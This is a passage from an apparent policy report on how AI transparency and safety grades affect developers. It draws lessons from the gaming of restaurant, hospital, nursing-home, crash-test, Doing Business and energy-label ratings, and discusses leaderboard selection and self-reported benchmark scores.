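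The environmental ratings that Chatterji and Toffel studied improved companies' conduct, but they came from an agency that investors paid for advice. The AI raters publish their grades for everyone and have no comparable group of clients ready to act on them.

There is better evidence that grades reach employees. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2024 edition of the transparency index led companies to set up internal procedures for answering it. In the 2025 edition, they thank 39 people at ten companies for engaging with the project, including Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Staff who have to answer 100 questions learn what their company doesn't publish, and some have the authority to change that. Their attention doesn't guarantee a high score, however, since Mistral received 18 points.

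Journalists covered the first transparency index in 2023, and Fortune and Axios have reported on the Future of Life Institute's letter grades. A journalist can't fine a developer or cancel a contract, so the coverage matters only if it reaches someone who can.

Reporters can also check what companies say about themselves. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) describes how, within months of the introduction of Apple's privacy labels, a journalist named Fowler compared several of them with the data the apps sent and found inaccuracies. Such checks are more valuable than repeating a ranking because they give developers a reason to tell the truth.

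### Lawmakers

The index team hoped from the start that governments would use its work. When the first edition came out, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quoted Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, on helping "other actors with greater teeth" change policy. Bommasani expected the scores to show European negotiators, then working on the AI Act, where developers disclosed too little.

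Wan and colleagues say that the Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, both incorporated the index. This is the team's own account of its influence, and the timing gives some reason to doubt it, because the European Parliament's negotiating position already required some of the disclosures that the index measured. The index may have made these requirements stronger or more precise, but it can't have been their only source.

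Influence through people is easier to document. Bommasani was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. But the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information they record, because the AI Act gives it no power to require more.

In March 2026, members of both parties introduced a new version of the American bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to write disclosure rules for developers of the largest or riskiest models. It covers many of the same subjects as the index:

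- the sources, size and composition of training data
- the computing power used to train and run a model
- a model's known risks, past changes and test results
- how the developer monitors and responds to incidents.

The bill doesn't mention the index and leaves out several topics the index covers, including data workers' pay, energy use and whistleblower protection. Its sponsors share the index team's complaint that the public generally can't find out what data developers used or how they trained and tested their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026).

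Developers have also influenced the bill. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, lead sponsor Don Beyer says he has had "lots of conversations" with the companies behind the models. The article also reports that companies want one federal standard instead of several state laws, so a developer may support mandatory disclosure for reasons unrelated to its grade.

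The bill exempts any "fully open-source model" but doesn't define the term. If the bill passed, the commission would have to decide which models qualify, and it could use openness grades to do so. A classification such as the one by White and colleagues would be an obvious place to start.

Lawmakers can impose the most serious consequences, but they have used the raters' questions more than the scores. This weakens each company's incentive to improve its grade. A higher grade would not exempt a developer from a disclosure law, which would apply to IBM (95 points) as well as xAI (14). A developer might even prefer to wait for the law, because it would force rivals to disclose at the same time.

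| Audience | Sees the grade? | Understands it? | Can make a developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Some do, through advisers such as Nemko Digital | Probably, if technical staff help to choose the model | Yes, by buying elsewhere, if another model is good enough |
| US federal agencies | The purchasing rule asks for model cards and mentions no grade | Unknown | Yes, by withholding payment or ending a contract |
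| People who download models | Rarely; they see the developer's own model card | Many have the technical knowledge | Slightly, through fewer downloads |
| Consumers | Rarely, because AI products don't display grades | They can read a letter or star, but may misjudge what it measures | Only if many of them leave |
| Investors | No documented case of one acting on a grade | They could, but may think a high score means giving away secrets | Yes, by withholding money |
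| Employees | Yes, if they help to answer the rater | Yes | Sometimes, by pressing for change from inside |
| Journalists | Yes | They understand the ranking, and can study the criteria | Only by influencing others |
| Lawmakers | Some do | Yes, and they find the criteria more useful than the scores | Yes, but high and low scorers face the same duties |

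## Gaming in restaurant, hospital, nursing-home and car ratings

Outsiders can rarely check whether an AI developer with a better grade behaves more carefully. Older ratings are easier to test because researchers can compare restaurant grades with records of food poisoning, and surgeons' scores with patient deaths. Some of these ratings changed behavior, but people also found ways to raise a grade without improving anything.

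### The Los Angeles grade cards

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants post their inspection grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the sudden change to test whether informing customers makes businesses improve. They had inspection scores, quarterly revenue from sales tax records, and hospital admissions for all of California.

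Compulsory posting of grade cards raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent. This estimate depends on separating the effect of the cards from the effects of two changes in the scoring rules. The first change, in July 1997, added about eight points by itself, and the second came two months after the cards. The county also gave every restaurant a card at its next inspection, so there was no comparison group of restaurants inspected without cards over the same period.

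Customers also responded to the cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Under compulsory posting, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and by 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the gain from an A came to nearly $15,000 a year. Owners therefore had a financial reason to seek an A, either by cleaning the kitchen or by persuading the inspector.

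Jin and Leslie knew that inspectors might have become more lenient, so they looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors could not alter. Admissions fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. This result became the best evidence that posted grades improve conduct. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the debates it identified. Fung and colleagues relied entirely on Los Angeles when they judged restaurant grades highly effective.

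### A salmonella outbreak behind the health effect

Ho and colleagues first planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that a trial could easily miss even a 20 percent fall. To find out why Los Angeles had produced such a clear result, they extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They also collected the infection reports that doctors and laboratories must file, which far outnumber hospital admissions.

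The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which struck the south of the state in the years before Los Angeles introduced grades. The outbreak's main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling by 1995, and they followed almost the same course in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
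|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year Los Angeles introduced its grade cards, cases fell by about 20 percent there and by 41 percent in Orange County. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which was largely unaffected by the outbreak. The end of the outbreak therefore looked like an effect of the grades.

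Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test. They reran the original analysis as if the other southern counties had adopted grades in 1998, though none had, and found a "grading effect" in those counties about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also found a fault in the original equation. The analysis was meant to compare foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect:

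effect = (F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere)

F is the change in admissions for foodborne illness after January 1998, and D is the change for other digestive disorders. Both changes in the table are in natural logarithms and are measured relative to the other southern counties, so −0.19 is a relative fall of about 17 percent.

| Type of illness | Los Angeles | Other southern counties | Difference |
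|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect is 0.02 before rounding, which is indistinguishable from zero. The original equation allowed the two types of illness to follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed they shared a single trend everywhere else. In the southern counties, one type fell and the other rose, so the equation averaged them to −0.05 for both. This made Los Angeles seem to have done much better than its neighbours and produced an estimate of −0.28, or a fall of about 24 percent.

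Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference between Los Angeles and the rest of southern California is not significant, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well. Such spillovers could explain part of the fall in illness after 1998, but not the part that came before grading began. Ho and colleagues tested for spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

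The reversal does not prove that the cards were useless. In the working-paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that better study designs cannot detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions. They also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The cards probably changed where people ate and what inspectors wrote down, but the evidence no longer shows that fewer people fell ill.

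Raters could easily make the same mistake with AI developers. Several developers expanded their safety frameworks while they were being graded, but legal deadlines were also approaching. A rater that compared developers only with their own past would attribute the law's effect to the grades.

### Inspectors near a grade boundary

If kitchens did not become measurably safer, scores may have risen because inspectors were lenient. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, and the results for San Diego stand out. A restaurant there needs 90 points out of 100 for an A. In November 2011, 703 restaurants had exactly 90 points and two had 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B, none had a C and the other 99.9 percent had an A, so customers could learn almost nothing from an A.

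Restaurant scores may cluster just above a grade boundary because inspectors are lenient or because owners clean just enough to earn an A. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (Makofske, 2017) separates these explanations using inspections in Los Angeles, where inspectors may deduct either two or four points for each of eleven types of violation, depending on how serious the problem is. The paper tests whether inspectors chose the smaller deduction more often when it would improve the letter grade.

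Across 140,163 inspections between 2014 and 2016, inspectors were 28 to 40 percent more likely to choose the smaller deduction for restaurants on the edge of a higher grade, even compared with slightly cleaner restaurants that were not on the edge. Makofske estimates that inspectors may have adjusted as many as 5,921 scores, about a quarter of those in which the choice of deduction could change the grade. About two-thirds of the restaurants that got a borderline A did so only once in the two years, although an owner skilfully aiming for 90 points should have managed it more often.

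Las Vegas provides more direct evidence. Inspectors there add up penalty points, and a restaurant with ten or fewer gets an A. Until 2013, each minor violation added one point. After that, inspectors still had to record minor violations, but these no longer affected the score. *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* (Makofske, 2022) tests whether inspectors then began to report more minor violations in kitchens where a single one would previously have lost the restaurant its A.

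Inspectors had been leaving out an estimated 90 percent of minor violations in kitchens that already had exactly ten points for serious ones, and 38 to 39 percent in kitchens with eight to ten points. These estimates assume that kitchens near the boundary did not commit more minor violations once those violations stopped carrying points. Makofske found the same pattern near the boundary for a B, a grade few owners would have been aiming for.

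Makofske suggests printing the numerical score beside the letter, as Georgia does, so that an extra point matters less to the restaurant. The Future of Life Institute already publishes averages with its letters, and the transparency index has no grade boundaries. Leniency near a boundary is therefore only a conjecture for AI grades. In the institute's July 2026 edition, Anthropic and xAI both fell just short of a higher grade, which a lenient panel would have given them.

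The 2025 transparency index has a clearer counterpart to San Diego's grade inflation. All 13 companies earned the point for disclosing their terms of use, so that indicator doesn't help readers tell which company is more transparent.

### New York's noisy grades

New York City introduced letter grades in July 2010. Inspectors count penalty points, and a restaurant needs 13 or fewer for an A. The grades vary much more than San Diego's, but Ho found that they predict very little about later inspections. A restaurant's score at one surprise inspection explained less than 2 percent of the variation in scores at the next, compared with about 25 percent in San Diego. Only 37 percent of restaurants that scored in the A range did so again at the start of the next inspection cycle, not much more than the 27 percent of B-range restaurants that moved up to an A.

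The scoring rules may be part of the reason. An inspector in San Diego takes off two or four points for any kind of vermin. New York has separate violations for rats, mice, roaches and flies, and 30 fresh mouse droppings in one area count for six points while 31 count for seven. Ho thinks such fine distinctions give inspectors more discretion and make their scores less consistent. Raters of AI developers who want a more precise measure face the same risk, although Wan and colleagues' scorers usually agreed with each other.

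Scores again clustered at the boundary. Before grading began, 1,424 inspections in Ho's records ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended with 13 and 1,416 with 14. A restaurant that missed an A at first got another inspection, usually within a month, and could then appeal. In *By the Letter of Law?*, Silver, Rothbart and Bae (2021) examined these appeals using 222,527 inspection records from 2007 to 2014. They found that restaurants were more likely to have violations reduced when a grade was at stake.

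AI developers have a similar opportunity when they respond to the transparency team's draft scores. Scores rose after they did so in 2025, but that isn't evidence of gaming by itself, since a company may have pointed to a document the scorers missed. If the team published the draft scores beside the final ones, outsiders could see which companies gained most by responding, and on which questions.

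A New York restaurant could post a "Grade Pending" sign in place of a B or C while an appeal was pending. Some owners found cruder ways to keep customers from seeing a grade. Ho cites reports that a bagel shop and several pizzerias registered as supermarkets or wholesalers to avoid grading, and a reader's tip that a C card fades within a week in direct sunlight.

AI developers' equivalent of "Grade Pending" is launching a model before publishing its safety documents. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in late August. In both cases, people chose whether to use the model before they could read about its tests. California's SB 53 now limits this practice by requiring large developers to publish their report by the time they launch a model.

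Where display is voluntary, a missing grade is harder to interpret. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, can choose whether to take part in grading, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 percent of inspections there led to a posted grade. They argue that some of the best restaurants don't disclose a grade because they expect customers to think well of them anyway. A famous AI developer might ignore a rater for the same reason, though this is only a guess.

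### What New York's grades changed

*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues, 2015) is the fullest evaluation of New York's scheme and uses city records on every graded restaurant before and after 2010. It reports that scores improved by about four points, or 17 percent of the earlier average, at the inspections that decided the grade. Ho, who had only the first 18 months of data, found no general improvement. Some of the 17 percent may reflect leniency or a hurried clean-up, because the deciding inspections include the second visits, where scores clustered most sharply at the grade boundary.

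The grades also affected restaurants' revenue. *What a Difference a Grade Makes* (Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 15,000 restaurants for 28 months and adjusted for how well each complied with the rules. Compared with a B, an A raised revenue and made closure less likely, while a C did the opposite. In a later version of the broader evaluation, Meltzer and colleagues found no average effect on the revenue of graded restaurants. The simplest explanation is that customers moved from restaurants with poor grades to those with good ones without eating out more.

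Because customers respond to grades, noise in the scores is a serious problem. If a grade poorly predicts how clean a kitchen will be next time, customers penalize some restaurants for bad luck. Their response also gives every owner a strong reason to seek an A, but not necessarily by making the kitchen cleaner.

The evidence on health has the same weakness in New York as in Los Angeles. In *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found that after grading began, salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year in the city relative to the rest of the state. But they also found that infections fell almost as fast in the surrounding counties as in the city, by 7.5 percent a year compared with 8.8 percent.

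Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city. That is more plausible for New York, where hundreds of thousands of people travel in to work, than for distant parts of southern California. But the city changed its inspection schedule, fines and training along with the signs. The researchers also could not tell whether the people who fell ill had eaten in a restaurant. Ho found no change in food poisoning complaints to the city's telephone line, or in internet searches for "food poisoning" relative to nearby areas.

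Grading also left a smaller share of New York's inspections for follow-up visits to the worst restaurants, a drawback its supporters had not expected. That share was 8 to 15 percent before 2010 and less than 5 percent afterwards, because inspectors were busy revisiting restaurants that wanted a better grade. Of those restaurants, 58 percent had scored in the B range. The city hired 20 more inspectors, so the number of visits to the worst restaurants may have fallen less than their share. Ho's finding is an example of the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort moves to whatever is rewarded.

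Two features limited gaming in these schemes. Inspectors arrived unannounced and collected the evidence themselves, so an owner could falsify a score only by influencing someone else. The authorities also published individual inspection records, which researchers used to expose the clusters of scores at grade boundaries. AI raters publish plenty of evidence but cannot make unannounced visits.

### Choosing easier cases

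A surgeon can lower their patients' death rate by operating better or by refusing the sickest patients. New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon may notice risks that the adjustment misses.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and three other economists tested whether this happened. They used Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states with states that had no report cards. They followed all heart attack patients, whether or not a surgeon operated on them, so if a hospital improved its own figures by turning away a dying patient, the death would still count in the study.

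After the report cards appeared, surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania performed bypasses on healthier patients than before, relative to surgeons elsewhere. Health was measured by how much hospital care patients had needed in the previous year. The number of operations rose, mainly among healthier patients. The sickest heart attack patients had worse outcomes and their care cost more. The economists concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run, although sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals that were better equipped to treat them.

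Other evidence is more favourable. Eric Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33 percent among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19 percent nationally. They found no sign that New Yorkers were having more trouble getting surgery. But the fall in deaths could partly reflect healthier patients rather than better surgeons, because the study covered only people who had surgery. In a 1996 survey in Pennsylvania, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. Dranove and colleagues studied only two states with report cards over a few years, so their results don't show whether the harm lasted.

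AI developers can choose their cases by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few developers could test several private versions there and reveal only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

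The best of many scores tends to be too high, even if every version is equally good. If 27 identical versions each receive a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true one on average. A developer that submits only one version gets no such advantage.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test several versions and that new votes after release correct a score that was high by luck. New votes do reduce this error, but a developer that tried more versions and kept the one voters liked best still has an advantage. The study is strong evidence that developers select results on a performance leaderboard, though it doesn't show that they do so for disclosure grades.

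Hospital regulators limited case selection by adjusting for patients' risks and auditing medical records. Counting everyone who needed treatment, as the economists did, is harder to evade. AI raters can similarly count every model a company releases. The transparency index scores only one flagship model per company, so a developer can document that model well and neglect the others. SemiAnalysis avoided this problem in its count of 857 Chinese models.

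### Inflating self-reported items

The American government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008. The overall rating starts with state inspections, and a home can then gain or lose one star for staffing and another for measures of residents' health. For years, homes reported nearly all the data behind those two adjustments themselves, so a home that inspectors rated three stars could reach five on its own figures.

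The stars gave nursing homes a reason to exaggerate. Rachel Werner and colleagues estimated in 2016 that one-star homes typically lost 8 percent of their market share after the ratings began, while five-star homes gained more than 6 percent. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Werner, which found that nursing-home report cards had minimal effect on patients' choices. Stars may have influenced patients more than the older, more complicated tables did.

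In 2020, Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues compared nursing homes' reports of falls with hospital bills. If a resident breaks a hip in a fall, Medicare receives a bill for the treatment, and the home should report the fall. Homes had reported only 57.5 percent of about 150,000 serious falls between 2011 and 2015. Some omissions were probably careless rather than dishonest, and hospital bills can also contain errors. Either way, families who compared homes by their reported falls were using figures that left out about two in five serious falls.

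Nursing homes could also inflate their staffing figures. They used to report staff numbers for the two weeks before an inspection, so a home that expected inspectors could bring in extra nurses. In 2018 the government began basing the staffing stars on payroll records. Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, by an average of 12 percent. Payroll records limited exaggeration because a home would have to falsify the same records it used to pay people.

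AI raters also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. In at least one documented case, a developer's figure differed from an outsider's, though it measured ability rather than safety. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. When the public version came out in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, measured its score at about 10 percent.

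Epoch offered innocent explanations, such as more computing power in OpenAI's test and a different selection of problems. The gap still shows that a self-reported result may not describe the product customers get. For safety practices, the closest case is California's allegation, not yet tested in court, that OpenAI promised closer monitoring than it carried out. It is only a conjecture that developers inflate their answers to raters to gain points. The best equivalent of payroll records would be the internal logs that embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to see.

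### Passing only the tested case

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a new crash test. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if the car had clipped a tree or a pole. Many cars did badly at first, and manufacturers strengthened them.

In 2016 the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles, all of which had the top rating, "good", for protecting the driver. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, was also rated "good" for protecting the passenger. Three were "acceptable", two were "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4, whose passenger door opened during the crash, was "poor".

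Seven vehicles are a small sample. The manufacturers had not cheated, since the institute said it had encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly. The institute later found that a driver in a car rated "good" was 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than one in a car rated "poor". The test therefore improved protection, but often only on the side of the car the institute measured.

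The insurers' institute quickly limited the problem by testing the passenger side too. It announced passenger-side ratings in 2017 and soon required a satisfactory result for its highest award. In the first group of 13 midsize cars, ten earned a "good" rating. European testers have also tightened their requirements over the years. The insurers' institute could respond quickly because it buys cars from dealers and crashes them itself, so it needs neither the manufacturer's permission nor its account of how the car performs.

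Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a close counterpart in AI. Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena ranking for its Maverick model, but voters had rated an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one that people could download. The experimental version had ranked second. When LMArena added the public version to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd. Meta had described the tested version as experimental, but LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules.

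A developer can also raise a model's test score by training it on the test's questions. No company in the 2025 transparency index earned the point for disclosing overlap between training data and test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much it raised any published score. A company could similarly game a disclosure grade by documenting only what the indicators mention and omitting related subjects. IBM followed the rater's examples closely in 2025, but that does not show that it left related subjects undocumented.

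A rater that kept some questions hidden to measure its own influence could also use them to detect gaming, as the insurers did with passenger-side crash tests. If a company answered nearly all the published questions but few of the hidden ones, its grade would mostly reflect preparation. Each set of hidden questions would work only once, and companies could fairly complain if a question covered information that no reasonable developer would publish.

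### Pressure on the rater

Those with a stake in a rating can also try to influence the people who produce it. From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rankings, and some were also shareholders in the bank or paid it for advice.

In 2021 the World Bank had the law firm WilmerHale investigate irregularities in the data for its Doing Business report. China ranked 85th in the draft of the 2018 edition. According to the investigators, staff changed some of China's data after pressure from senior leaders, and China ranked 78th in the published report. At the time, the bank was asking its members for more capital and needed China's support. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition.

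Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her role. She had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, whose board kept its confidence in her. The bank abolished the ranking in September 2021. The process had begun when staff reported the irregularities internally in 2020, and the bank had kept enough of the earlier data for investigators to reconstruct the changes. These safeguards exposed the manipulation, but only years after governments and investors had read the altered ranking.

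AI raters have fewer obvious ties of this kind, since no developer owns a share of the Future of Life Institute or the transparency index. But AI companies fund a good deal of academic and nonprofit research, and they control access to information that raters want. FrontierMath is not a disclosure label, but it had a documented conflict of interest. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems, and Epoch AI disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3's result. Epoch later said it should have been more open, and nothing suggests that OpenAI altered a score.

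It is unknown whether any developer has pressed a rater to change a disclosure grade. The two main raters protect themselves against this in different ways. The transparency team publishes a reason for every point, so a company's rivals would be able to see if it had been favoured. The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, which makes it harder for a company to pressure any one of them, but outsiders are also less likely to notice if an expert gives in.

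## Raising the standard and making labels compulsory

Diners in San Diego learned little from restaurant grades, because nearly every restaurant had an A. An authority can fix this by making the top grade harder to earn. If businesses can choose not to display a poor grade, it can also make the label compulsory. Both remedies have drawbacks, which are easiest to see in the labels on appliances, cars, food and routers.

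### The ratchet effect

Suppose an AI developer would gain 10 this year by publishing the results of a risk test. It expects the rater to respond by also asking for the code behind the test next year, which would make it lose 15. Publishing would therefore leave it 5 worse off over the two years. If it stays silent and the criterion stays the same, it neither gains nor loses. It therefore stays silent, even though publishing would benefit it this year.

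Whether the developer publishes depends on how much publishing would influence the rater. If the rater will adopt the harder criterion anyway, the developer loses 15 whether or not it publishes, and by staying silent it also gives up the gain of 10. The developer holds back only if publishing raises the probability of the harder criterion by more than about 67 percentage points, because two-thirds of 15 is 10.

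One company among thirteen rarely has that much influence. IBM may be an exception. Wan and colleagues report that in 2025 it satisfied six indicators that no other company did, and a rater can learn from those answers how much a company can disclose. But IBM was evidently not holding back, since it raised its score by 31 points that year.

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the general case in 1980, in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. A manager earns a bonus of b for each unit of output above a target, and the next target rises by a fraction λ of any excess. An extra unit today therefore earns b but makes every later target harder. If r is the interest rate per period, the manager acts as if the bonus were only

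b × r / (r + λ)

Suppose the target rises by half of each improvement, so λ is 0.5, and interest is 7 percent a year. With a new target every year, the effective bonus is about 12 percent of b. With a new target every ten years, interest compounds to about 97 percent over each period, and the effective bonus is about 66 percent of b.

A rater can therefore weaken the ratchet by revising its criteria less often. If the developer's cost of 15 came after ten years instead of one, its present value would be about 7.6, and the developer would publish. A rater can also announce a schedule of harder criteria in advance and keep to it, so that companies can't delay the changes by holding back.

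### Resetting the EU energy label

European energy labels date from 1992 and originally graded appliances from A to G. Refrigerators and other appliances then improved beyond what the scale could distinguish. According to The Conversation's *Why are the European energy labels changing again*, a scale from A+++ to D followed in 2011. Adding classes above A spared manufacturers a downgrade, but it meant that A was no longer a good grade. In a 2012 experiment with German television buyers, Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen found that the extra classes made people give less weight to efficiency than the A–G scale did.

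The new classes filled up too. By 2017, more than 90 percent of washing machines and similar appliances sold were rated A+, A++ or A+++, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers about the rescaled EU energy labels and ecodesign measures*. In Europe Direct's *New EU energy labels applicable from 1 March 2021* (2021), the energy commissioner gave a similar figure for the weeks just before the reset.

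A 2017 law required a return to the A–G scale. Class A should be empty when a new label is introduced, to leave room for better products. The Commission must consider another reset when further progress is likely and either 30 percent of units sold are in class A or 50 percent are in classes A and B. The intended gap between resets is about ten years.

The new labels reached shops in March 2021. That spring, Schischke, Berwald and colleagues counted the models in each class on a German price comparison site (*Energy efficiency of consumer electronics and household appliances in the European Union*, 2021).

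| New class | Washing machines (748 models) | Dishwashers (819 models) | Televisions (825 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 24% | 1% | 0 |
| C and D | 46% | about 50% | two models |
| E and F | about 12% | 48% | 30% |
| G | two models | 1% | 70% |

The figures count models rather than sales, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier 90 percent. They still show how hard it is to set a new standard correctly. The dishwasher scale worked as the law intended, while the television scale was so strict that it barely distinguished one set from another. The Commission's planners had expected 12 percent of electronic displays to be in class G, but 70 percent of televisions were.

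The washing machine scale was too easy. According to a draft of the rules, published by the Swedish Energy Agency (2018), no machines were expected to be in class A at the start, and most models were expected to take at least ten years to get there. Within five weeks of the launch, 18 percent of models were in A and 42 percent were in A or B. Schischke and colleagues found that most of these were large front-loading machines, which the efficiency formula has long favoured. Manufacturers had also known the thresholds for two years, so some may have designed machines to meet them, in which case part of the crowding was a success.

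Manufacturers mostly adapted. Siemens' *New Energy Label* acknowledges that the A+++ scale no longer guided buyers as well as it once did. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) says 63 percent of the dealers it surveyed found relabelling easy or very easy. Some trade associations, including those for lighting, complained about having to change labels on products already in transit.

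Buyers had more to get used to, because an appliance rated A+++ could become a B or a C without any change in the machine. Manufacturers supplied both labels for four months, but the two were rarely comparable because the tests had often changed along with the scale.

Resets are also slow. The 2019 resets took four to five years from the start of the review to publication. By June 2026, the Commission had missed its legal deadlines for eight other groups of products, including ovens, air conditioners and water heaters. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a rater of those models can't rely on a procedure that takes years even for a regulator with legal powers.

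The label contributes less to energy savings than its fame suggests. In a 2024 survey, three-quarters of Europeans said it directly influenced what they bought. The Commission estimates that labels and minimum efficiency standards together cut the average household's energy bills by about €317 in 2024. It attributes 27 percent of the savings, or roughly €86, to labels and most of the rest to minimum standards, which ban the least efficient products. These estimates come from a model rather than an experiment, and the effects of the two policies are hard to separate. For example, the share of refrigerators and freezers rated A+ or better rose by 15 to 38 percentage points, depending on the country, after minimum standards tightened in 2010 and new label classes arrived in 2011.

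### Harder stars for cars

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing programme backed by European governments, motoring clubs and insurers, has repeatedly tightened its star ratings since it published its first results in 1997. Manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 earned four within months, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five. In 2009 Euro NCAP began to give each car a single rating that covered its protection of adults, children and pedestrians as well as its equipment for avoiding crashes, so a car that protected only its driver well could no longer get five stars.

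Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and, after raising its standard, none in 2017, although the car was largely the same. To help buyers compare ratings, Euro NCAP shows the year of each test and treats ratings more than six years old as expired. Buyers can then compare two recent cars fairly, but they can't use the stars to compare a new car with an old one.

Manufacturers can't avoid a harder test by withdrawing, because Euro NCAP can buy a car and crash it without their consent. Euro NCAP also publishes its plans years ahead, so designers have time to prepare, and building a safer car today doesn't bring the next test forward. This weakens the ratchet without requiring a ten-year wait.

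The stars also reflect real differences in safety. In 2002 Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared injuries in the two cars involved in Swedish two-car crashes. Cars with three or four stars had about a 30 percent lower risk of severe or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating. That supports the rating as a guide for buyers, but it does not show how much of the improvement in cars was due to the stars, since crash regulations were tightening at the same time.

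### Comparable scores or a demanding standard

The two main AI indices have made opposite choices about how much to change between editions. Wan and colleagues used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, then rewrote most of them for 2025 because the industry had changed. For example, developers now train models on much more than text collected from the web, so the new edition has separate indicators for public datasets, web crawling, users' data, licensed data, data people create for training, and data generated by other models. For most of these, a company must name its five largest sources.

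The Future of Life Institute has kept the same six broad domains since the first edition of its index, and the number of indicators grew only from 33 in July 2025 to 37 a year later. This makes grades easier to compare across editions, but not fully comparable. An expert may require more for a C than the year before, even if the indicator has not changed, and readers would have no way of knowing.

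When a standard stays the same, readers can tell whether a company has changed, but companies learn how to meet the standard and parts of it go out of date. Revising it gives readers a better description of the present, but they can no longer follow the trend from earlier years, so nobody can say exactly how much the harder questions lowered transparency scores in 2025.

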